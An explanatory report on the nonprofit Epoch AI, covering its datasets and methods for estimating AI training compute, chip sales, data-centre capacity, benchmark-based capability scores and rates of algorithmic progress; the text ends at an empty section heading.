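# Epoch AI's trend data and its use by AI developers, investors and governments

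## What is Epoch AI, and what does it publish?

Epoch AI is a nonprofit research organisation headquartered in San Francisco. Seven researchers founded it in 2022. It collects data on artificial intelligence (AI) and publishes most of it for free. Its best-known figures are estimates of how much computation goes into training AI systems. Others cover the chips, data centres and money behind those systems, and how well the systems do on tests. Governments, AI companies, investors and journalists use the data. Since 2022, people who worry about the dangers of advanced AI have disagreed over whether publishing it speeds up AI development.

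### The quantities Epoch measures

A modern AI model is a very large collection of adjustable numbers, called parameters. To train one, a developer repeatedly runs examples through it, measures how far off the output is, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. Each arithmetic step in this process, such as multiplying two numbers with decimals, is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. Researchers write these totals as powers of ten, so 1e25 FLOP is a 1 followed by 25 zeros. In a 2026 summary of its findings, Epoch AI put the largest known training run, for Grok 4 from Elon Musk's company xAI, at about 5e26 FLOP.

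Language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT, read and write text in tokens, units somewhat shorter than an average English word. A bigger model needs more arithmetic per token, and a longer training text has more tokens, so both raise the compute. Scaling means deliberately increasing model size and the amount of training text, because models trained with more compute and data tend to be better. Epoch writes in *AI scaling* that adding compute, power and data "has consistently led to better performance".

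A frontier model is, loosely, one of the most capable or most compute-intensive models of its time. Epoch AI counts a model as frontier if it ranked in the top five by training compute when it was released. As recently as July 2026 it used the top ten, so counts of frontier models from before and after the change are not comparable. Epoch also classifies every model trained with more than 1e23 FLOP as "large-scale", a fixed threshold that appears in some AI regulations. Grok 4's training compute was about 5,000 times that threshold.

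### The paper that came first

Epoch AI grew out of a data-collection project. According to its *Making sense of AI*, volunteers began gathering information on hundreds of machine-learning models in 2021 because they believed the field had too much hype and too little measurement. That start date is probably why one of Epoch's pages gives 2021 as its founding year. The first big result came in February 2022, when *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) estimated the training compute of 123 milestone systems going back to 1952.

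Earlier estimates of how fast training compute was growing disagreed. In 2018 Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, then at OpenAI, looked at 15 systems and found that training compute doubled every 3.4 months. Three years later Alex Lyzhov added seven newer models and concluded that growth had stalled, because GPT-3, the model trained with the most compute in 2020, had used only 1.5 times as much as AlphaGo Zero in 2017.

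Sevilla and colleagues' dataset had about three times as many models as earlier ones. They plotted each model's compute against its publication date on a logarithmic scale, where steady doubling is a straight line. They then fitted lines to different periods and found three trends. The last column below converts each trend's doubling time into yearly growth.

| Trend | Systems in the fit | Doubling time (range) | Growth per year |
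| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before deep learning, 1952–2010 | 19 | 21.3 months (17 to 29) | 1.5× |
| Regular-scale models, 2010–2022 | 72 | 5.7 months (4 to 9) | 4.3× |
| Large-scale models, late 2015–2022 | 16 | 9.9 months (8 to 17) | 2.3× |

The first trend line roughly follows Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Growth sped up around 2010, when deep learning (neural networks with many layers) became popular. Then, starting with the Go-playing program AlphaGo in late 2015, large companies began to train models with 10 to 100 times more compute than the trend predicted. On this reading, the earlier analyses disagreed because each had few data points and fitted a single line to two separate groups of models.

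The third trend is the least certain. The researchers picked by intuition which systems counted as large-scale and justified the choice afterwards with a statistical cut-off. They wrote that they were not confident in the distinction, and that the slower growth of the large models might be noise. When they looked only at record-setting models, compute grew just as fast after September 2015 as before. Later data support their doubt. Epoch AI now estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, doubling roughly every five months. That estimate covers a different set of models, but a forecast of frontier compute based on the ten-month doubling time would have been far too low.

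The dataset and an interactive chart went online with the paper. When Epoch AI announced itself as an organisation later that year, it noted that Our World in Data, *The Economist* and the OECD had already featured the work. The founders were Jaime Sevilla, Tamay Besiroglu, Lennart Heim, Pablo Villalobos, Edu Roldán, Marius Hobbhahn and Anson Ho. All except Roldán, a software developer, had co-written the paper. Sevilla became director and Besiroglu associate director. Rethink Priorities, a research nonprofit, acted as fiscal sponsor, providing a legal and financial home until Epoch became an independent nonprofit in early 2025.

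### From forecasting transformative AI to informing society

In that first announcement, Epoch AI set itself a narrow mission, to "clarify when and how transformative AI capabilities will be developed". Transformative AI means systems that could change society as much as the industrial revolution did. Epoch AI expected the answers to help grantmakers, policymakers and technical researchers make decisions about AI strategy. It planned both to collect data on trends and to build quantitative models that forecast advanced AI. It would use the trend data as input to the models, and the models would help it decide which trends to study.

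Three years later, in Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025), Sevilla gave a broader mission of "improving society's understanding of the trajectory of AI", and named policy experts, journalists and AI developers among the audience. Transformative AI no longer appears in the mission. He reasoned that people who know more about AI will make better decisions on average, but added that he would not agree with every decision the work informed. Epoch as an organisation takes no position on whether advancing AI will be good for society.

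The 2022 announcement already committed Epoch to releasing data and helping other researchers build on it, and the staff still study the same kinds of trend, but the intended audience has changed. The second mission easily includes an investor deciding whether to buy chip stocks, who had no obvious place in the first, so it matters which statement Epoch is judged by.

### Why outsiders have to estimate

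Hardly anyone outside the company that trains a model knows how much compute the training used. Epoch AI says it does its data work because most information about AI would otherwise stay with a few people close to the technology, and officials, journalists and outside researchers would get incomplete and delayed information.

The gaps in public disclosure are large. In *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, analysts at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download, found no sign of which chips developers had used for at least 40% of top models. Chip companies do not consistently publish exact sales either, though Epoch AI credits Nvidia, the largest AI chip designer, with the most informative disclosures. What developers do release may be of little help. Epoch AI mentions cases where the only clues are "months" of training time or "trillions" of data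 points.

Most of the figures that others quote as "Epoch data" are estimates that Epoch derives from public information. If a developer has not published a model's training compute, Epoch's staff calculate it from the model's design and the amount of training data, or from the chips used and how long they ran. For other quantities, they use company accounts, news reports, building permits and satellite photographs. The error margins vary widely from one entry to the next.

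### What it publishes

By late November 2026 Epoch AI offered well over a dozen datasets under a licence that lets anyone reuse them with credit. These are the main ones:

- The AI models database continues the dataset of the 2022 paper. It holds training compute, parameter counts and costs for more than 3,700 models, up from just over 800 notable ones when Epoch AI first opened its data hub. A model can earn the label "notable" by, for example, beating the state of the art, collecting over 1,000 citations or reaching a million monthly users.
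- Epoch AI's *Machine learning hardware* gives the specifications of over 180 AI chips, mostly from manufacturers' datasheets.
- For AI chip sales, Epoch AI estimates how many chips Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei have delivered each quarter, with their combined computing power, cost and electricity draw. Companion datasets cover who owns the chips and how much computing power the leading developers use.
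- Epoch AI's *GPU clusters* lists over 500 large installations of AI chips and supercomputers. Epoch has retired it and sends users to the data-centre database instead.
- Epoch AI's *Data centers* tracks the construction, power and computing capacity of 96 large AI sites, using satellite images and permits.
- Epoch AI's *AI companies* brings together revenue, funding, staff numbers, usage and compute spending for the firms that develop leading models.
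- The benchmarking hub collects scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems for AI models. Epoch AI runs some of the tests itself and takes other results from outside sources.
- The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) boils those scores down to one number per model.

Smaller collections include a daily archive of job postings at OpenAI and Anthropic, surveys of how Americans use AI, and a count of mathematics papers that acknowledge help from AI. Epoch also writes reports, a newsletter called *Gradient Updates*, and short "data insights", each built around a single chart. It has developed its own benchmarks too. The best known is FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

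Epoch's focus has shifted from models to infrastructure. When it launched its data-centre database in late 2025, as the Frontier Data Centers Hub, the database covered 13 large American sites with about 15% of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. By September 2026, it covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The 96 sites it covered in November can draw about 19.6 gigawatts, including cooling and other overheads, compared with New York City's peak demand of 11 gigawatts.

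A model's capability can't be looked up in a document, so the ECI estimates it from benchmark scores. Once the best models all score near 100% on a benchmark, it no longer separates them, and a newer, harder benchmark gives little information about the weak models of three years ago. Epoch AI therefore combines 41 benchmarks into one scale, using models that were tested on more than one of them to link the benchmarks. If several models get 90% on test A and 20% on test B, then B is harder, and a new model tested only on B can be placed on the same scale as an old one tested only on A.

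In mathematical terms, each benchmark gets an S-shaped (logistic) curve with a difficulty *D* and a steepness *a*, and a model of capability *C* has the expected score

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

so that a model whose capability equals the difficulty should get half marks. A statistical fit finds the values for all models and benchmarks at once. The zero point and the units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI sets them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 of August 2025 scores 150. Only differences mean anything: ten points should be an equally impressive step anywhere on the scale. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a score.

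ECI scores are all fitted together, so a model's score can shift a little when results for other models are added. A specialised model can score low even if it excels at its speciality. Developers can also train towards particular benchmarks, which inflates their models' scores, and Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models (those anyone can download) do this more. If so, the index makes the gap between open and proprietary models look smaller than it is.

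### Size and reach

All the figures on Epoch's size and audience come from Epoch itself. For its first year, it reported 13 staff, equivalent to nine full-time posts, and a single grant of $1.96 million from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. For 2025, it reported 21 full-time staff, $10.3 million raised from donors and collaborators, and $5 million spent (Epoch AI, 2026). Epoch is still small for the number of databases it maintains.

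Epoch AI's audience grew faster than its payroll. It counted 987,000 active website users in 2025, more than four times as many as in 2024, and 107 "notable mentions" in media and reports, about twice as many. Its examples include a Federal Reserve note and the International Energy Agency's report on energy and AI. Epoch does not define "notable", and a mention shows that a writer found a number useful, not that anyone acted on it. Its output has also shifted towards this wider readership. In 2025 it published 14 reports and papers, 30% fewer than in 2024, and 38 data insights. It also published 40 issues of its newsletter, ten times as many as in 2024.

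## How are the compute and hardware figures made, and how reliable are they?

When a developer keeps a model's training compute secret, Epoch's staff mostly estimate it by counting the arithmetic operations used in training or by working from how long the chips ran. Sevilla and colleagues adopted both methods from Amodei and Hernandez's 2018 analysis. The current rules are in Epoch AI's *Estimation*, part of the database's documentation.

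### Counting the arithmetic

When a token passes through a model, each parameter multiplies one number, and the model adds the product to a running sum. That makes two FLOP per parameter per token. This forward pass produces the model's prediction. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how much each parameter contributed to the error, and it takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. Two FLOP forward and four backward make six:

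training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

If the developer runs the same text through the model twice, its tokens count twice. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the estimate is

6 × 4.05e11 × 1.56e13 ≈ 3.8e25 FLOP

The shortcut is inaccurate for some model designs. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only some of its parameters, so Epoch AI counts only the active ones. The shortcut can also overstate compute for small models, which may keep a large share of their parameters in lookup tables that turn tokens into numbers, because looking up a value takes no arithmetic. For the original transformer of 2017, the design behind today's language models, Epoch's layer-by-layer count is 7.0e18 FLOP, while the shortcut would give about 9.5e18.

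### Timing the chips

The other method needs no knowledge of the model's design:

training compute = number of chips × seconds × peak FLOP per second × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that chips actually reach. It is never 100% in a large training run, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or other chips. In 2022 Sevilla, Heim and colleagues recommended assuming 30% for large language models and 40% for other models, but said they were uncertain which rate was best. Epoch AI now gives 30% to 50% as typical for large runs.

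For Llama 3.1 405B, suppose that 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips ran for 72 days, at a peak of about 1e15 FLOP per second and 40% utilisation. A day has 86,400 seconds, so

16,000 × 72 × 86,400 × 1e15 × 0.4 ≈ 4.0e25 FLOP

This is within about 5% of the first answer, but other plausible inputs would give a much larger gap. At 30% utilisation the total would be 3.0e25, and at 50% it would be 5.0e25. The 72 days are also an assumption, so the example illustrates the method without testing it.

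A chip's peak speed depends on how many bits it uses for each number. An H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so a wrong guess about the format doubles or halves the estimate. Epoch uses a language model to sort systems by number format, and it got 4% wrong in a check of 192 systems.

Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it has enough information, because that avoids guessing the chips' utilisation. When a developer keeps a model's size and training data secret, Epoch can only estimate from the chips. For GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, Epoch's staff roughly worked out the hardware and training time from second-hand reports.

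When even the hardware is unknown, Epoch AI uses a third method, inferring compute from benchmark scores. Staff take models with known compute, fit a curve of score against compute for each benchmark, and use the curves to estimate how much compute would explain the scores of the model in question. This assumes that the developer gets about as much performance out of each FLOP as its rivals do. For the leading language models of 2024, Epoch therefore fitted the curves only to models at least about as efficient as the Llama 3 family. The method would still overestimate the compute used by a developer with unusually good algorithms. Because it assumes that more compute leads to better scores, its estimates also cannot be used as evidence for that relationship, and Epoch tells users to exclude them from such analyses.

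All of these methods count only part of the compute a developer uses. According to Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, the usual measure is the compute needed to train the final version of a system, which excludes abandoned runs and small experiments. Compute for fine-tuning, the later training that adapts a finished model, goes in a separate column.

### Which models get in, and how uncertain they are

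A model can enter the database if it is reliably documented, learns from data, and has been trained rather than only proposed in theory. Staff find candidates in literature reviews, conference papers, news coverage and announcements by the main developers. According to Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, they aim to add the most prominent releases within days, but less prominent models can take months.

Most of the trend analyses use the narrower set of notable models. A model can qualify through a benchmark record, citations, user numbers, historical significance or training cost. The cost threshold is $1 million in 2023 dollars or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model to date, whichever is higher. Epoch sets the citation threshold at 5,000 in its documentation but has given 1,000 elsewhere. Staff can also add models they consider equally notable.

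Coverage is best for language and vision models since 2018. Of the 3,545 models in the database in June 2026, only 215 were from before 2010, and most of those were found through textbooks and reviews. The long historical trend line, which goes back to the 1950s, therefore depends on which early models later authors chose to include.

Epoch AI grades each record by how far off its figures might be, at 90% confidence. The table shows what each grade means for a model recorded at 1e25 FLOP.

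| Grade | Possible error | True value likely between | Typical case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confident | 3× either way | 3.3e24 and 3e25 | The developer reported everything, or left out only the utilisation |
| Likely | 10× either way | 1e24 and 1e26 | Another important detail, such as the number format, is ambiguous |
| Speculative | 31× either way | 3.2e23 and 3.1e26 | Staff had to assume plausible hardware and training time |

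Even for a "Confident" record, the top of the range is nine times the bottom, and for a "Speculative" one it is almost a thousand times the bottom. The grade describes the least certain of three values (compute, parameters and dataset size), so the compute figure may be more certain than the grade implies. The online chart marks speculative models with a small question mark, according to Epoch AI's *AI models*. That warning is easy to lose when someone copies a single number into a slide.

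### From single estimates to a growth rate

To get a growth rate, Epoch AI fits a straight line to the logarithm of compute, as in the 2022 paper. If the line rises by *b* powers of ten a year, compute grows by a factor of *g* = 10^*b* a year, and the doubling time in months is

12 × log 2 / log *g*

Fourfold growth a year, for example, means doubling every six months.

The analyst first chooses which models to include. For one analysis of the frontier, Epoch AI dropped models from before 2018 and those fine-tuned from another model, which left 63. For another, it tried the top 5, top 10 and top 15 models by compute and found no statistically significant difference in the slope, so the cut-off seems to matter little for the overall trend, at least over that period.

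Epoch AI has given several growth rates over the years. In 2022 it found growth of about 4× a year for notable models between 2010 and 2022, and in 2024 it recommended 4–5× as a summary of the recent trend. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) used 4.6×. Epoch's 2026 summary gives 5×, with a 90% range of 4× to 6×. The last column shows what each rate amounts to if it holds for six years.

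| Source | Growth per year | Growth over six years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 finding | 4× | 4,100× |
| 2024 recommendation | 4–5× | 4,100× to 15,600× |
| 2025 report | 4.6× | 9,500× |
| 2026 summary | 5× (4–6×) | 15,600× (4,100× to 46,700×) |

Growth of 4× a year and growth of 5× a year lead to totals that differ by a factor of 3.8 after six years. The two figures don't contradict each other, since they describe different sets of models over different periods, and the older rate lies at the edge of the newer range. But anyone projecting from either figure should use the whole range, because its two ends differ by a factor of 11 after six years.

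The trend can be this precise even though single estimates may be wrong by a factor of 3 or 30, because random errors largely cancel out when the line is fitted to dozens of points spanning several powers of ten. An error common to all the models, such as a utilisation rate that is always too high, moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope. Errors that change over time are worse because they do change the slope. If the estimates started out right but drifted steadily to a third of the true values over six years, true growth of 5× a year would look like 4.2×. This could happen if developers became more secretive and outsiders guessed too cautiously, and the drift wouldn't show up in the width of the fitted range.

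### Counting chips from company accounts

Epoch AI estimates chip sales from financial data. For Nvidia, its *Methodology* starts with the revenue in the company's accounts. In the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, Nvidia's data-centre business took in $115.3 billion, of which $102.3 billion came from computing products. Epoch AI splits each quarter's revenue among chip types using Nvidia's statements to investors, then divides by estimated prices to get the number of chips. For the third quarter of 2024, it estimated that Nvidia sold about 791,000 H100s and H200s (a close relative of the H100) at around $25,000 each, with a 90% range of 676,000 to 930,000 chips.

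Google doesn't sell most of its TPU chips, so the estimates rely on the accounts of Broadcom, which supplies them. There is less evidence for Amazon and Huawei. For each of the first three quarters of 2024, Epoch's table lists 100,000 Huawei Ascend 910B chips, with a note calling the ranges "relatively unprincipled", and 125,000 Amazon Trainium2 chips, with no range. These look like longer-term guesses divided evenly among the quarters, so they can't show whether sales rose or fell within the year. The world total is more reliable, because Nvidia accounts for over 60% of it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives a range of about 1.5× either way for most of its estimates.

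To add up different chips, Epoch converts them into H100-equivalents. It divides a chip's peak speed with 8-bit numbers by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. One million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI reported in November that Broadcom's TPU shipments in the third quarter of 2026 rose by about 65% in units but doubled in H100-equivalents, because the newer chips were faster.

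In October 2026 Epoch AI found that the computing capacity sold each quarter had grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. It had grown roughly 6× in 2023, when companies rushed to buy the new H100 after ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the signs of this aren't statistically significant. They may only reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had not yet booked any sales of its next chip, Rubin, by the end of its July quarter.

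An earlier Epoch figure of 3.3× a year is easy to confuse with this one. It measures growth in total available capacity, not in the capacity added each quarter, and it starts in 2022, so it includes the 2023 surge. The two measures can differ even over the same year. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the world's stock of AI compute tripled while new installations grew 2.7×.

Epoch also simplifies its estimate of the chip stock by counting chips on delivery, although some wait months before they go into service, and by not subtracting chips that owners have retired. It argues that retirements matter little for now because recent shipments are much larger and make up most of the total.

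The H100-equivalent is the weaker part because it measures only peak arithmetic, and chips also need memory and fast connections to each other. In November 2026 Epoch AI published an index that takes these into account for inference, the running of trained models. By that index, the world's capacity to run AI agents, which work through long tasks step by step, grew 4.6× in a year, while capacity measured by peak 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6×. The growth rate of AI hardware therefore depends on what people want to use it for, and a forecast of AI agent use based on H100-equivalents would have missed much of the growth.

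### Measuring data centres from permits and satellite images

Sales figures show how many chips exist but not where they are, so Epoch's staff use satellite images, permits and company announcements to locate large sites and estimate each building's power capacity. They divide that capacity by the power the likely chips need to estimate how many chips the site could hold. For example, an Nvidia server with eight H100s draws 10.2 kilowatts, so a site with 100 megawatts available for such servers could hold about 78,000 H100s. The staff assume a site uses whichever chips were selling most at the time, adjusting for owners such as Google, which mostly uses its own. The chips are easier to identify and count when owners disclose them, as a few do. xAI, now part of SpaceX, disclosed the chip types and numbers at its two Colossus sites.

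In June 2026 Epoch AI reported that the largest computing capacity at any one site had grown 3.3× a year since August 2024, doubling every seven months. It rose from about 80,000 H100-equivalents at a Google site to about 760,000 at Meta's Prometheus.

This rate is much less certain than the one for chip sales. It is based on only about ten record-holders over less than two years. For each one, Epoch estimates an 80% chance that the true capacity is within a factor of 1.3 of its estimate, and an 80% chance that the opening date is within three months. When the researchers reran the analysis 1,000 times with random errors of about that size, the middle 90% of results ranged from 2.3× to 5.1× a year, which means doubling every five to ten months. The result could also change if they missed a large site, most likely one outside the United States.

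The trend is also not a forecast for the next year. In the same analysis, the researchers expected no site to be much bigger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, when two very large sites would bring the record back to the trend. Extending the trend line would give a new record in early 2027, but none of the known construction projects could deliver one by then.

Epoch AI found in September 2026 that power capacity at the largest site had doubled every ten months, more slowly than computing capacity, because newer chips do more arithmetic with the same electricity. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which used Epoch's dataset of chip clusters, found that the performance of the leading systems had doubled every nine months. The number of chips and the performance per chip each grew by 1.6× a year, so each accounted for about half of that growth. The dataset covered only an estimated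 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity.

The size of a building doesn't reveal the size of a training run either. An owner can split one site among many customers or uses. Developers can also link several sites for one run, although this was still uncommon in mid-2026.

### Checking the estimates

The chip figures have had the best outside test. Nvidia has disclosed how many Hopper and Blackwell chips it shipped, and Epoch AI writes that these disclosures corroborate its estimates. This is Epoch's own judgement, but anyone can repeat the comparison because Nvidia's figures are public. Epoch has no such check for its Amazon numbers. It bases the minimum on large known data centres and the central estimate on indirect evidence.

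The chip and site data can also be checked against each other, but only loosely. In March 2026 the sites in Epoch's data held an estimated 5.2 million H100-equivalents, about a quarter of the 20.2 million that chip companies had sold by the end of 2025. A site total higher than total sales would have revealed a serious error. Because the site total is so far below sales, the site estimates could be far too high without this comparison showing it.

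Estimates for closed models are the hardest to check, because only people at the companies that kept the numbers secret could confirm them. It is easier to test the formulas on open models, whose design and training data are public. But the large errors in closed-model estimates usually come from guesses about a model's size, training data or hardware, and tests on open models don't measure the accuracy of those guesses.

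Small mistakes get through. The table behind the June data-centre finding included a leftover entry called "TEST for cooling quantities", with numbers copied from a Google site in Omaha. The duplicate was far too small to affect the record, so it didn't change the seven-month result, but it showed that nobody had cleaned the table before publishing it.

Users can email Epoch about errors, and individual records include notes on how staff made the estimate. Changes to estimates are harder to trace. Epoch AI's *Changelog* for the models database lists three documentation updates from June 2024 to July 2025, but no revisions to individual models' records. Researchers who cite a figure would do well to save a copy of the data.

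### What secrecy does to the series

Many notable models have no compute estimate. According to Epoch AI, 44 of the 70 notable models from 2023 that weren't adaptations of earlier ones had an estimate. Its researchers tested whether the missing estimates would distort their projections of how many notable models there will be, and found that they made little difference. The gap could matter more at the frontier, where a few models determine the trend and the missing ones may be among the largest.

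The largest known training run in Epoch's 2026 summary is still Grok 4, from July 2025. The fitted trend implies a run about five times larger by July 2026. Developers may not have trained anything larger than Grok 4, or one may have done so and outsiders lacked the information to estimate its compute. The published series looks the same in both cases, so a flat stretch at its end is weak evidence that scaling has stopped.

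A new flagship model may use less training compute than the last, so it is also unsafe to fill the gap by assuming an increase. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released that February. A newer and more capable model can sit below an older one on the chart because developers can also improve models through better algorithms or more training after the main run. Epoch records some of that later compute in a different column. If developers shift more of their compute to later training, the main column will become a poorer guide to how much compute it takes to build a leading model.

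Epoch AI's *Please Report Your Compute* describes an opinion piece in *Communications of the ACM*, a computer-science magazine, in which Epoch's researchers called on developers to report their compute routinely. They argued that this would help outsiders work out how much of AI's progress comes from scale and how much from new algorithms, and would give companies and governments something concrete to regulate.

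## How does Epoch estimate algorithmic progress and the supply of training data?

Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. It comes from better model designs, training methods and training text. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date. If a developer trains a model with 1e25 FLOP and methods three times as efficient as last year's, its effective compute is 3e25 FLOP in last year's terms.

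No document records the efficiency gain, so researchers infer it from the improvement that growth in compute can't explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists estimate productivity, as the growth left over after counting capital and labour. Any errors in the rest of the calculation also end up in the estimate.

### A trend fitted to a decade of language models

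Epoch's most cited estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They gathered test results for more than 400 models published between 2012 and 2023, about 231 of which had enough detail to use. The tests measure how well a model predicts the next token in Wikipedia articles or in the Penn Treebank, an older collection of English text. The score is a loss, so lower is better.

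They started from a scaling law that other researchers had published in 2022 with a model called Chinchilla:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Here *L* is the loss, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants. A larger model or a longer text shrinks one of the two fractions, and *E* is the loss that would remain however far the developer scaled. Ho and colleagues then replaced *N* and *D* with effective values that grow with the publication date *Y*, counted from a reference year *Y₀*:

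N_eff = N × e^(n(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D × e^(d(Y − Y₀))

If a 2022 model predicts text better than a 2018 model with the same parameters and data, the date terms account for the difference. They represent growth in effective parameters at a rate *n* and in effective data at a rate *d*. Compute is roughly 6 × parameters (*N*) × data (*D*), so effective compute grows at the rate *n* + *d*. The fitted constants imply an *n* of about 0.06 a year and a *d* of about 0.90, so effective compute doubles every ln 2 / 0.96 years, or 8.7 months.

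The published halving time for the compute needed is 8.4 months, the median over many resampled versions of the dataset, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This means the compute needed falls by a factor of 2.7 each year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3, which people usually round to 3×.

The estimated split between better use of data and better use of parameters is unreliable. The constants imply that nearly all the progress came from better use of data, but neither date term was statistically significant on its own. When resampling raised one, the other fell, and only their sum was stable. The team also tried about 90 versions of the equation and ranked them by how well they predicted models left out of the fit. The ten best gave a median of 7.8 months and a wider interval, 1.5 to 17.6 months.

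The uncertainty has since grown. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an Epoch AI newsletter essay by the 2024 paper's joint first author, Anson Ho, gives an interval of 1.5× to 64× a year, recalculated on updated data. That means a halving time of 2 to 20 months, a range far too wide to treat "eight months" as a measured constant.

Extrapolating the trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency. Physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same years, so scaling contributed more than algorithms did. Ho and colleagues noted that they never directly observed a 22,000-fold gain in their data, and warned that recent innovations might bring little benefit to very small models.

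### Two faster estimates

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, replaced text prediction with a broader measure of performance. Google DeepMind funded the work, and two of its researchers are co-authors. The study put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale, using the method that also produces the Epoch Capabilities Index. It then related a model's capability *C* to its training compute *F*:

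C = k × ln F + b

The slope *k* is how much capability rises with a given increase in compute, and *b* is the quality of the algorithms. To estimate *k*, the researchers compared models within a family, meaning models of different sizes that a developer trains with the same recipe. Only three families had enough data: Meta's LLaMA, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with four models each.

The average *k* was 0.168. Among the most capable models of their time, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. This estimate depends heavily on the model family used to calculate *k*. Llama 2 alone gives 4× a year and Llama 3.1 alone gives 20×, because a lower *k* attributes less of the improvement to compute and more to algorithms. The researchers were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no strong reason to drop it.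 Their full range is 1× (no progress) to 50×.

The highest figures come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. The analysis combines Epoch's compute estimates with scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis. For each of a series of score thresholds, it identifies the first model to reach the threshold and each later model that did so with less compute than any before it. A line through those models shows how fast the compute needed to reach that threshold falls. The median rate over the thresholds is 16× a year, and a weighted average is about 60×.

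The table converts each yearly factor into a halving time, just as a growth rate converts into a doubling time.

| Estimate | What it covers | Fall in compute needed per year | Halving time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Main training run, text prediction, 2012–2023 | 2.7× (1.8× to 6.3×) | 8.4 months (4.5 to 14.3) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Benchmark capability of leading models | 6× (1× to 50×) | 4.6 months (2.1 months to never) |
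| MIRI, median | Catching up with earlier models, 2023–2025 | 16× | 3.0 months |
| MIRI, weighted average | The same | 60× | 2.0 months |

The first two rows matter most for forecasting the frontier. If training compute grows 5× a year, as Epoch estimates, then algorithmic progress of 3× a year makes effective compute grow 15× a year, and progress of 6× makes it grow 30×. After three years, effective compute would have grown about 3,400× at the lower rate and 27,000× at the higher one. The difference is smaller when measured in time, since a thousandfold increase takes 2.6 years at the lower rate and 2.0 years at the higher one. The full Rosetta Stone range gives a much wider spread for the same increase, from 15 months to more than four years.

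### Why the estimates differ

Multiplying MIRI's 60× by 5× would be a mistake, because the 60× describes how fast a follower can reach a level that someone else has already reached. Followers know the goal is possible, and they can train on the leader's outputs, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI cites, kept 97% of the capability of the language model BERT with 3% of its training compute, not counting the compute used to train BERT itself. Distillation reduces the compute needed to copy a capable model, which matters for how quickly dangerous abilities spread, but it doesn't by itself let the leading developer go further. The Rosetta Stone study tried to exclude distilled models for this reason, though developers often don't say which models they distilled.

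MIRI's method is also sensitive to outliers. One threshold gave a rate of about 30,000× a year, partly because Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released about a week after Grok 3, matched it with far less estimated compute. Because the method always picks the model with the least compute, an underestimate of compute can set the trend. An early version of the analysis gave about 200× a year, mostly because of a couple of apparent errors in Epoch's database.

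In the comments under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* on the forum LessWrong, a reader argued that the result was driven by Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, two models that used unusually large amounts of compute. A rerun without them gave a weighted average of 44× and the same median of 16×, and the reader withdrew the claim. The reader then made a forecast for one threshold that implied a 13-fold fall in compute over the next year, but warned that this target would overstate real progress. The author's best guess was 20×, with an 80% range of 2× to 200×. Their views were closer than the 60× in the title suggests, and both thought 3× was too low for catch-up progress.

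Estimates of algorithmic progress also depend on the performance level chosen as the target. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* makes this point about an earlier study of image recognition, which found that the compute needed to match the 2012 model AlexNet had fallen 44-fold. Better algorithms seem to add little if the target is easy enough for old methods to reach soon with more compute, but they seem to account for nearly all the gain if the target is so hard that old methods might need an enormous amount.

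Newer models have better algorithms but also tend to use more compute, which makes the two effects hard to separate. This problem affects the 2024 estimate more than the others. A fit can separate the effects only because some recent models are small, and the correlation still widens the interval. The Rosetta Stone paper avoids much of this problem by estimating *k* within families, but this means relying on 12 models.

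The 2024 equation also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date, although some are clearly better than others. Parker Whitfill, who has published his own estimate, argued that this assumption could bias the result in either direction, and Ho accepts that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower than the paper's.

### Gains that depend on scale

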